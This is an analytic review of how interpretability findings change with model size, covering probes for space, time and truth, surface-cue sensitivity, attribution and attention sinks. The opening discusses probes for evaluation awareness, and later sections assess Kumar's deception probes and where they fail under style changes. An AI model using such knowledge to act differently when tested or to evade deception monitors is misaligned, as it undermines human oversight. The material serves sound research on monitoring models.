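Size can also change the layer at which a linear probe detects a property most accurately. Researchers probed 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families for evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between a test and ordinary use. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer with the most accurate probe moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones.

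The peak may come earlier in larger models because a wider model can separate more properties before its later layers combine them. Another possible reason is that the probe in a large model detects the format of the prompt. Test questions often have numbered options or standard instructions, and an early layer can encode these without representing the concept of being tested. An earlier peak could therefore reflect a more superficial representation.

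The layer where a probe is most accurate can also be unstable. If the probe is nearly as accurate at layer 5 as at layer 25, a little noise can move the peak from one to the other while the representation hardly changes. A full accuracy curve with error bars would show whether the information actually becomes readable at an earlier layer.

Not every property moves this way. Deng and colleagues found that emotions had their strongest effect in the middle layers and abstract concepts in the late layers of both the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. They located these layers by editing the hidden states rather than reading them, and changing a property does not necessarily affect the answer in a layer where the property is easy to read.

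## Are concepts easier to read out of larger models with a probe?

Linear probes usually become more accurate as models grow, and researchers have taken this as evidence that larger models represent the world better. But a probe's accuracy also depends on its training labels and the number of weights it has.

### Probes for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They collected the names of almost 40,000 places worldwide and built separate datasets of places in the United States and New York City. Three other datasets paired historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines with dates. They ran each name or headline through the models and saved the hidden state of its last token at every layer.

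For each layer, they trained a ridge regression. If each row of A is a hidden state, and the matching row of Y contains the true coordinates or date, the regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on new names using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. They also withheld whole blocks of data, such as a country or a decade, and measured the error on those:

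| Dataset | R², 7B → 70B | Error on withheld blocks, 7B → 70B |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 → 0.911 | 0.170 → 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799 → 0.864 | 0.192 → 0.188 |
| New York places | 0.219 → 0.359 | 0.473 → 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 → 0.835 | 0.133 → 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 → 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.564 → 0.746 | 0.264 → 0.200 |

R² rose with each increase in model size in every dataset. Small neural networks used as probes did little or no better than linear regression. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have coherent representations of space and time, which they call basic ingredients of a world model. They don't claim that the models can simulate how the world changes.

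The withheld blocks test the serious objection that a probe could produce a good map even if the model had no representation of distance or direction. If a hidden state records only that a place is in Peru, the regression can learn from its labels where Peru is and put every Peruvian place there. It could do the same for every other country. It can't do this for Peru if its training data include no places there.

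The error in the last column is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than its own predicted location is. Random predictions would score 0.5. The probes did much better than that for most datasets, and they tended to put a withheld country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the models encode geography, because broader regional features could produce the same result. Between 7B and 70B, the error fell by about a quarter for release dates and headlines but hardly changed for world and US places. The larger model therefore seems to have a more general representation of time, but there is little sign of this for space.

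Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world-map test on smaller models from many families. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map, and R² generally rose with size within a family. The improvement was uneven, and in larger models the errors differed more from country to country. Size was not the only influence, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as the 1B Pythia model. Gurnee and Tegmark found a large gap between Pythia and Llama 2, and suspect that it comes from training data, since Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

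A model can learn a map from simple statistics, because texts often mention neighbouring places together. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the coordinates of places in Middle-earth by counting which names occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that language models encoded little more geography than Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. Larger models encoded more than smaller ones, which the paper attributes to indirect patterns of co-occurrence. Recovering an accurate map from a model therefore doesn't show whether it has learned superficial statistics or a model of the world.

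### How labels and model size combine

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured the effect of size much more systematically. They built six datasets with up to a million labels each, covering properties such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one says that he served in the Marine Corps. They needed such pairs because a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases could separate the labels in 14 public safety datasets with an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00.

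They trained probes on 20 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One type of probe reads the last token at a single layer, and the other, CC++, reads every token at all layers. A probe's error is 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe for true statements fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. Wu and Wei describe the lowest error that a probe can reach on a model with N billion parameters as

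floor(N) = A/N^α

With D labels, the error is

error(N, D) = floor(N) + (0.5 − floor(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

For this probe and family, A is 0.147, α is 0.216 and B is 3,427. Each doubling of model size lowers the floor by about 14%. The last fraction is the share of the gap between chance and the floor that remains. Labels and size affect it only through the product D√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap.

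Suppose a team wants a probe with an error of 0.15. Solving the formula for D gives

D = (B/√N) · 0.35/(0.15 − floor(N))

The Qwen2.5 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters, which gives a floor of 0.095 and a requirement of about 7,900 labels. The 72B model has a floor of 0.058 and needs about 1,500 labels, roughly 80% fewer. This is partly because the factor √N divides the requirement by 3.1, and partly because the lower floor makes the target easier to reach.

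The measured drop in labels needed was larger, from about 16,000 for the 7B model to about 790 for the 72B model. The 3B model needed 8,500, fewer than the 7B model, so the formula describes the overall trend better than it describes individual models.

The exponent of 1/2 on model size is also approximate. Fitting the exponent freely gave 0.51 for the seven Qwen2.5 models, and fitting one shared exponent to all five families gave 0.47. But when Wu and Wei fitted each family separately, with the same probe and task, the exponent ranged from 0.11 for Ministral 3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. Replacing √N with the model's width worked almost as well, with a typical deviation of 0.024 instead of 0.023. Width grows roughly as N^0.44 in Qwen2.5, so we can't tell from these measurements whether the saving in labels depends on width or on the total number of parameters.

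The floor also depends on training. With a million labels, the last-token probe for true statements had an error of 0.286 on OLMo 3 7B after 10,000 training steps, 0.111 on the released 7B model, and 0.072 on the 32B model. The rest of the 7B model's training therefore lowered the error more than the increase in size to 32B did.

Factual knowledge probably explains part of the trend too. If a small model never learned where Bruce Darnell served, no probe can recover the answer from its hidden states. A larger model may therefore have a lower error because it has stored more facts, even if it represents truth in the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error on harmful requests fell by 25% with each doubling of size, and recognising those requests depends less on obscure facts.

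### When the probe creates the trend

Probes can also appear to get much worse as models grow. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested four sizes of Gemma 3. Kumar used a system prompt to tell each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions from the last token of the answer. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, and tested the same probes again.

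In a second experiment, Kumar trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on plain answers and four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC in both experiments:

| Training and test answers | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, plain test | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Plain training, eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
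| Plain training, four styles (second experiment) | – | 0.916 | – | 0.921 |
| Varied training, same four styles (second experiment) | – | 0.979 | – | 0.983 |

In the second row, deception seems to become harder to detect as models grow beyond 4B, until the 27B probe does no better than chance. Kumar argues that probes trained on plain answers learn incidental differences in style, which larger models remove by following style instructions more closely. With varied training data, the 27B probe did as well as the 4B one, and Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the entire decline.

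That conclusion is too strong, given the third row. In the second experiment, the 27B probe trained only on plain answers scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 on the same styles in the first. Kumar attributes this difference to the choice of layer, which was 34 in the second experiment and 27 in the first. Varying the training styles added only 0.06. The 4B probe trained only on plain answers also improved on these styles between the two experiments, from about 0.78 to 0.92, and the change of layer at 27B can't explain that. The downward trend seems to come from how Kumar built and tested the probes, but training data was probably not the only cause.

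It is also unclear whether the probes detected deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes identified these examples about as well as they identified real lies, with an AUROC of 0.998 or more for both groups at 4B and 27B. Kumar acknowledges that the probes may detect whether the model was told to deceive rather than whether its answer is deceptive. Training on varied styles would not remove this problem, because every style includes the instruction to lie.

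If the probes had found an abstract representation of deception, they should also have worked on other kinds of lie. Kumar tried them on cases in which a model's stated answer contradicted its estimated belief. The scores were 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147, from the smallest model to the largest. In three of the four models, the probe therefore tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

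### What a probe can learn by itself

A wider hidden state gives a linear probe more weights to adjust. A probe for latitude has 4,096 weights in Llama 2 7B and 8,192 in the 70B model, enough to fit arbitrary labels for thousands of training examples. It still has to predict new examples, but it may do so by memorising features that recur in them, such as particular words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Their main task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Bridge" might always have label 17, for example. No language model can have learned these labels in training, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

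selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo's representations, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

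Accuracy and selectivity can also rank representations in opposite orders. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). The same could happen between model sizes. If a larger model raised accuracy from 90% to 95% and control accuracy from 60% to 75%, selectivity would fall from 30 points to 20.

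Such a fall would not prove that the larger model's representation was worse. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A larger model might represent each word's identity more clearly, which would make random labels easier for the probe to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label.

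A control task works best when it targets the shortcut a particular probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined probes that could have scored well by detecting only a state's position, because success rates differed between positions. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B. For the world-map probes, a suitable control would move each country to a random position. If a probe learned the scrambled map as well as the real one, it would probably be detecting only each place's country.

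Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but two of their results suggest that larger models did not do better only because their probes had more weights. Neural-network probes were no more accurate than linear ones on the same hidden states. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the CC++ probe grew from 21,504 weights to 655,360, but the number of labels it needed to get halfway to its floor fell from about 8,200 to 240. Extra weights alone would normally increase the number of labels needed.

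Another check, which Lin's team used in the brain studies, is to compare the trained model with an untrained one of the same width. Hidden states differ from word to word even with random weights, so subtracting the untrained model's probe score removes some of the advantage of width.

Researchers can also give every probe the same number of inputs. Godey and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of width by joining each hidden state to a copy of itself, which made the probes slightly less accurate. This test shows very little, because the copy adds no new directions. If the two copies of a state h have weights w₁ and w₂, the prediction is

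w₁·h + w₂·h = (w₁ + w₂)·h

which a probe on the original state could also make. In ridge regression, the only real change is that splitting the weights equally between the copies halves the penalty.

Projecting all the models' states down to the same number of dimensions is a better test. Kumar did this using each model's largest principal components. With three components, the AUROC on plain answers was 0.816, 0.963, 0.845 and 0.819 from 1B to 27B, so it did not rise steadily with model size. With ten, it was at least 0.977 in every model. This comparison can miss a property that varies too little to appear in the largest components, so random projections of equal size would be a useful second check.

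### From readable to used

Even a selective probe may find a direction that no later layer uses. For example, the probe itself may compute latitude from the model's country features.

In a small experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the 7B model uses the information their probes read out. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes, and found one in layer 19 whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade. They held the neuron's activation at a series of fixed values while the model processed the prompt. This changed the predicted token for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from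 that layer.

This is better evidence of use than the correlation, but it doesn't show that the neuron represents only dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark set it to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten tokens whose loss rose most were digits of a year. Most of the others were parts of titles, such as the names of albums and singles. The neuron might therefore also help the model recognise that a text is about popular music.

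They ran these interventions only on the 7B model, so the results can't show whether the 70B model also relies more on its representations of dates, which are easier to read with a probe. Xun compared six model sizes in a steering experiment but found no reliable effect at any of them.

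## Do larger models rely less on surface cues?

Even if a model has the right information, its answer may depend on an incidental word in the prompt. Researchers can test for this by adding a misleading word and measuring how much the answer changes.

### Words that happen to be in the prompt

Language models tend to favour a token simply because it appeared earlier in the text, a tendency that Niu and others named contextual entrainment in 2025. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how it changes with model size. They gave models factual prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", either alone or after a short context that contained a wrong answer, called the distractor. For each token t, they calculated

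Δ(t) = logit of t with the context − logit of t without it

The table gives the average Δ for the distractor in the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested:

| Context | Example | Distractor | 410M | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals | 2.09 | 2.72 |
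| Random | Telescope. | Telescope | 1.68 | 2.78 |

Raising a token's logit by Δ multiplies its odds against any token with an unchanged logit by e^Δ. A false statement therefore multiplied the distractor's odds by roughly 130 in the 410M model but only 8 in the 12B model. A random word multiplied its own odds by about 5 in the 410M model and 16 in the 12B model.

Seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, showed the same split. They were all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the larger Pythia models had fewer tokens per parameter than the small ones. Differences in tokens per parameter are therefore unlikely to explain the split.

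Kukreja and colleagues propose that two tendencies get stronger as models grow. Copying raises the probability of any token in the context, regardless of its meaning, while filtering suppresses content that conflicts with facts the model learned in training. A false claim about Germany triggers both, but filtering grows faster, so the claim has less effect on larger models. The word "Telescope" contains no false claim to filter, so only the increase in copying shows. On this account, a model can become less sensitive to one surface cue and more sensitive to another as it grows, whereas all four numbers should fall if abstraction simply replaced heuristics.

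The evidence for filtering is good for counterfactual contexts but weaker for related ones. After a false statement, the distractor's logit was 12.08 in the 410M model and 10.08 in the 12B model, so the statement influenced the larger model less. After a related statement, the logit rose from 11.58 in the smaller model to 12.07 in the larger one. The related statement added less to the logit in the larger model only because the logit without any context rose even more, from 6.80 to 8.39.

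Stronger copying doesn't necessarily produce more wrong answers either. A random word reduced the correct answer's lead over the distractor by more in the large model (2.4) than in the small one (1.4), but the large model started with a much larger lead. Judging by the average logits, the lead after the random word was still about 9.0 in the large model, compared with 7.5 in the small one.

Copying can also be reasonable, because a text that opens with "Telescope" is more likely than most to mention telescopes again. A model that predicts text well should therefore raise that token's probability. Kukreja and colleagues measured only outputs and did not trace the effect to particular heads or layers, so "copying" and "filtering" describe two patterns of behaviour that may or may not come from separate mechanisms.

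### English with the words rearranged

If larger models depend less on the form of a text, they should handle strange word order better. Linguists call an artificial language "impossible" if it breaks rules that all human languages are thought to follow. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models would learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Kallini and others challenged this in 2024 after finding that small GPT-2 models learned ordinary English more efficiently than impossible versions of it.

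Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the test with larger models. They applied several rules to about 10 million words of English and fine-tuned pretrained models on each altered version and on a control with normal word order. They then compared perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on new text. The table shows how much higher it was than on the control for three of their five Qwen2.5 models:

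| Change to the text | 0.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in even positions moved before the rest | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Shuffled in a fixed order for each sentence length | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Part of the sentence after a marker reversed | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Verb's number marker placed four words later | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Shuffled at random | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

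The first four changes follow a rule, so a reader who knew it could recover the original sentence, which isn't possible after a random shuffle. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on syntax and more on meaning, so they can learn an impossible language as long as its meaning is recoverable.

However, most of the improvement comes from one model, the 14B. From 0.5B to 7B, a 14-fold increase in size, the gaps hardly changed, and the fixed-shuffle gap grew slightly. The smaller GPT-2 model had much larger gaps, including 58% on the fixed shuffle, but it also used a different tokenizer and trained on a tiny fraction of the text that Qwen2.5 did.

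The results for the random shuffle suggest the opposite. Between 0.5B and 14B parameters, perplexity fell by 8.9% on normal text but by only 5.0% on randomly shuffled text. Jia and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the loss of meaning, but the gap is equally consistent with larger models relying more on word order and therefore losing more when the order is random. Low perplexity on the fixed shuffle is also ambiguous, because a model might achieve it by learning the reordering rule precisely, which is knowledge of form.

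The reported perplexities also seem too low. For a sentence of eight different tokens in random order, even a predictor that knew the eight tokens in advance would face 8! equally likely orders, so its perplexity could not average less than (8!)^(1/8), or about 3.8. Qwen2.5 14B scored 3.44 on randomly shuffled text without knowing the tokens. Many sentences in the data are short pieces of conversation, which lowers the limit, but the score is still hard to explain unless the average includes very predictable tokens, such as padding. Including them would make every gap look smaller than it is.

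Jia and colleagues removed the output of the attention or MLP module in one layer at a time and measured how much perplexity rose. As the models grew, the rise from removing a module in the upper layers shrank from about 7 to 0.5, while the rise for the lower layers stayed near 1. Earlier research links lower layers with syntax and upper layers with meaning, and the team interprets the result as a sign that larger models process meaning better.

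This comparison is misleading because it uses absolute increases in perplexity. GPT-2 started from a perplexity of about 23 and Qwen2.5 14B from about 2.5, so a 10% increase would be 2.3 points for GPT-2 but only 0.25 for Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-2 also has only 12 layers, compared with 48 in Qwen2.5 14B, so each layer does a larger share of the computation. In the 14B model, the pattern reversed, with the lower layers mattering more than the upper ones. If lower layers handle syntax, this suggests that the largest model depends more on syntax than the smaller ones do.

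### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) studied which words in a prompt cause a model to choose one token over another. It used the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3 and prompts from IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions.

One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style with no commas. After writing "In the land of thy golden halls", the 0.6B model added a comma, although continuing with "and" would have followed the instruction. For cases like this, the team calculated

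logit difference = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides this difference among the parts of the final layer and passes each share back through the network to the input tokens. A token with positive relevance pushed the model towards the wrong choice, and one with negative relevance pushed it towards the right one. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had negative relevance, but it did so only in the 4B model and not in the 0.6B model.

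On average, too, instruction tokens had zero or positive relevance in the 0.6B model and clearly negative relevance in the two larger ones. The relevance of the task description and the answer written so far was also more negative in the larger models. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more to what the task requires and depend less on superficial continuation of the preceding words.

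Their method does identify tokens that matter, since masking about two of the highest-scoring ones was enough, on average, to change the model's choice. But there are two reasons to doubt what the comparison between model sizes shows.

First, the team chose the cases because the 0.6B model had failed them, so almost any other model, even another of the same size, would probably do better on them. A balanced test would also include prompts on which the 4B model failed and the 0.6B model succeeded.

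Second, relevance scores are shares of the logit difference, so they tend to become negative whenever a model switches to the right token, whatever the reason. In the cases that the larger models still got wrong, the scores were nearly the same at all three sizes. More interestingly, the change occurred in every part of the prompt rather than only in the instruction.

Tan and colleagues found a similar shift without any change in model size. They followed OLMo 3 7B Think through its later training, again using cases that an early checkpoint had failed. The relevance of instruction tokens became steadily more negative during fine-tuning, and the relevance of the task description and previous answer dropped sharply early on. Training can therefore produce the pattern that seemed to come from adding parameters.

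### Features shared between languages

Features that respond to both an English sentence and its French translation can't be responding only to the wording. Anthropic's 2025 article *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

This is some of the better evidence for greater abstraction, because it measures abstraction across wording using features inside the models. But it does not isolate the effect of size. Anthropic has not published the parameter count of either model, and a more recent or more capable model may also have seen more multilingual text. As with sparse autoencoders, the proportion of shared features could also depend on the dictionary researchers use to find them.

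A shared feature may also represent only a topic, such as bridges and rivers, and not what the bridge crosses.

### Following the rules of an invented language

Success on an unfamiliar task is another sign of abstraction, but it can depend heavily on how a model is trained and used. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to models without examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

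One task separates contextual entrainment from following instructions. The prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, and asked either for an ordinary English story or for a story in a new language built from those pairs. After the team removed reasoning and other surrounding text, they counted how many of the letter pairs in the output came from the list:

| Model | English story | Story in the new language |
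|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen with thinking | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo | 0.6% | 71% |

Including the list in the prompt made all the models slightly more likely to use the rare pairs in English, as contextual entrainment would predict. This effect was tiny compared with that of instructing the models to use the pairs. Llama, a 70-billion-parameter base model that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

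A harder task required translation into a language with about 17 rules, written mostly in numbers and punctuation. The team scored each output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct answer. Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65. The next-best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen without thinking therefore scored at most 0.06, although it has the same parameters as Qwen with thinking.

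Across all the tasks, performance correlated at 0.71 with whether thinking was on, 0.71 with fine-tuning and −0.46 with parameter count. Zimmerman and colleagues call these results exploratory. The correlation with size deserves little weight because it covers five systems, two of which are the same model, and depends on an unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4o. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen is much more informative. It shows that success on an abstract task can change enormously while size stays fixed, though it doesn't show that size is unimportant.

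The team infer abstraction only from the models' outputs. Their argument is reasonable for the translation task, because copying symbols from the prompt would not produce a correct answer. But it can't show whether the models represent the rules abstractly in their hidden states or apply them one at a time in their written reasoning.

### Heads that respond to content or to relations

Abstract and content-specific processing can also coexist in one model. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 language models. Irrelevant details often changed the answers. When told that some coffee was on a table and that someone had turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. The models were similarly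 sensitive to such details.

To find out what caused this in the models, the researchers examined individual attention heads. Suppose a problem begins "The painting is North of Ali." They made two kinds of altered problem:

- Changing "North" to "South" alters the relation and the correct answer.
- Changing "painting" to "mountain" alters the content but leaves the correct answer the same.

They copied one head's output from an altered problem into the original and measured the change in LD, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one:

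effect of the head = LD before the copy − LD after the copy

A head was abstraction-sensitive if copying from problems with a different relation had a larger effect than copying from problems with different content, and content-sensitive if the reverse was true. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers.

The researchers then set the outputs of selected heads in Gemma 4 12B to zero and compared the model's answers with people's. Removing content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match, and did so more than removing random heads. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. The pattern held across 15 models, and removing content-sensitive heads also weakened the models' preference for correct answers. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models contain abstract representations but that their humanlike answers depend mainly on matching familiar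 patterns.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. But people answered only 71% of the problems correctly, so the content-sensitive heads partly contribute a tendency to make the same mistakes as people. Setting heads to zero can also impair the model in general. And if other heads can take over from the abstraction-sensitive ones, removing the abstraction-sensitive heads would have little effect even though the model normally uses them.

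The definition of an abstraction-sensitive head is also quite loose. A head that merely copied the word "North", a surface cue, would count as abstraction-sensitive because it would respond when "North" changed to "South" but not when "painting" changed to "mountain". Rewording the relation, for example as "Ali is South of the painting", would show which heads represent the direction and which respond to the word.

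The main analysis compares types of head, not model sizes, so it can't show whether the balance changes with scale. It does show that a model with 12 billion parameters can still depend heavily on irrelevant content. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% correct, better than people, and their answers were less humanlike. Studdiford and Lupyan tested these two models only through their outputs, and suggest that the models' advantage may come from post-training that helps them form abstractions suited to the task. Running the same interventions on several sizes of model from one family, with the same post-training, would separate the effect of scale from that of post-training.

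### Abstraction in a small model

Part of the claim about surface cues is that small models mostly learn specific word patterns. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this by tracking GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, through training. They checked whether it learned facts about individual verbs first and generalised later, or learned about whole classes of verbs from the start.

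One experiment used sentences that ended in "to the" after verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", or verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Verbs of giving usually lead to a recipient, such as "the public", and verbs of motion to a place, such as "the airport". The experiment averaged the model's next-token probabilities for each verb over many sentences, then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the averages for pairs of verbs. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

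The two classes began to separate about 50 training steps before verbs within either class began to differ from each other. For a second pair of classes, which take "with" instead of "to", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. The model never learned about individual verbs first, whereas a simple baseline that counted which words occurred near each verb developed differences between individual verbs before the classes separated clearly.

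So even a small model can generalise over words early in training, without first memorising many separate examples. But these early generalisations may be better described as coarse than abstract. A model that has not yet learned to distinguish "give" from "sell" will treat them alike, and it may learn the broad difference between giving and going first because that difference is large. Jian and Manning measured only predictions, at one model size, so their results do not show how the model represents these classes or whether a larger model would form them sooner.

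## How do attention patterns change with parameter count?

Attention weights are easy to compare across model sizes because researchers can read them directly from a model, without training a probe. In several model families, the bigger models have a larger share of heads that attend almost entirely to the first token of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. This trend affects almost any average taken over a model's heads.

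### Why heads attend to the first token

The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token.

A head that gives 95% of its attention weight to the first token is effectively switched off, adding very little to the residual stream, because that token's value vector is close to zero.

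The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. Many models also begin each text with a special marker. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives heads a stable target without content. The marker's state is the same in every text because it can't attend to anything that comes after it.

Attention sinks also form without the marker. Barbero's team trained models of about 120 million parameters, and those that had not learned to rely on a marker at the start used whichever token came first as the sink. In models always trained with the marker, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

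### Sinks and the mixing of information

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. Each attention layer blends the states of several tokens, and after many layers the states could become too similar to tell apart. The team derived an upper bound on how much a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

effect ≤ C^L · Σ (product of the attention weights along a route)

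Here C is an upper bound on how much any layer can amplify a change, and the sum runs over every path from i to j through the layers. Each weight is a total over a layer's heads, plus a term for the residual connection.

A change to a later token can't travel through the first token, since the first token never attends to later ones. Suppose each layer has one head, which gives 0.8 of its attention weight to the first token and leaves 0.2 for routes that can carry the change. Ignoring the residual path, all the routes through three layers have a combined weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.008, compared with 1 if no weight went to the first token. The real reduction is smaller, because information can also move between tokens in one layer and stay in the residual stream for the other two.

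To test this, the team changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens' states. As they expected, it spread much further when they removed the start marker. But a model that depends on the marker may simply malfunction without it, which happened to their small models.

Their test of context length is more convincing. They trained 120M-parameter models on texts cut to different lengths, keeping the total at 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although all models reached similar losses. Sinks can therefore become common without an increase in parameter count.

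### More sinks in larger Llama models

The bound also allows more mixing in models with more layers and heads, so Barbero and colleagues predicted that larger models would have more sinks. They tested this on Llama 3.1 with a metric from earlier work:

sink metric = 100/(LH) · Σ 1[ā > ε]

L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, and ā is the average weight that one head gives to the first token from all positions in the text. The term 1[ā > ε] equals 1 if that average exceeds the threshold ε and 0 otherwise. The metric is thus the percentage of heads that count as sinks. The team usually set ε to 0.3 but used a stricter 0.8 for Llama 3.1, with 170 prompts:

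| Model | Sink metric | Total heads | Heads per layer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.97 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.49 | 5,120 | 64 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.29 | 16,128 | 128 | 126 |

The paper's introduction describes the last figure as almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model, but the metric counts heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention weight. If 78.29% of heads do this, the first token receives at least about 63% of the total attention.

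The team predicted this trend, but it comes from three models in which depth, width and the number of heads all increase together. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) found a similar trend across three model families, including Qwen models from 0.5B to 72B. The paper measures a head's activity as 1 minus its weight on the sink, so its finding that larger models leave more heads underused is largely the same observation.

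Controlled experiments suggest that the size of the heads affects the share of sinks more than their number does. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), increasing the dimensions per head from 8 to 128 steadily raised the share of sinks, while adding more heads of the same size had little effect. Head size can't explain the trend in Llama 3.1, however, because all three models have heads with 128 dimensions.

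Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B help separate the effect of parameter count from that of the number of layers and heads, because the larger model has fewer of both. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) ran both models on sequences of 256 tokens and looked for heads that gave the first token a weight of at least about 0.12, which is 30 times what it would get from uniform attention. At least 70% of heads in Pythia 410M were mainly of this kind, but only 54% in Pythia 1B. This fits the mixing explanation better than an effect of parameter count. It doesn't fit the result on head size, since the 1B model's heads are four times as wide.

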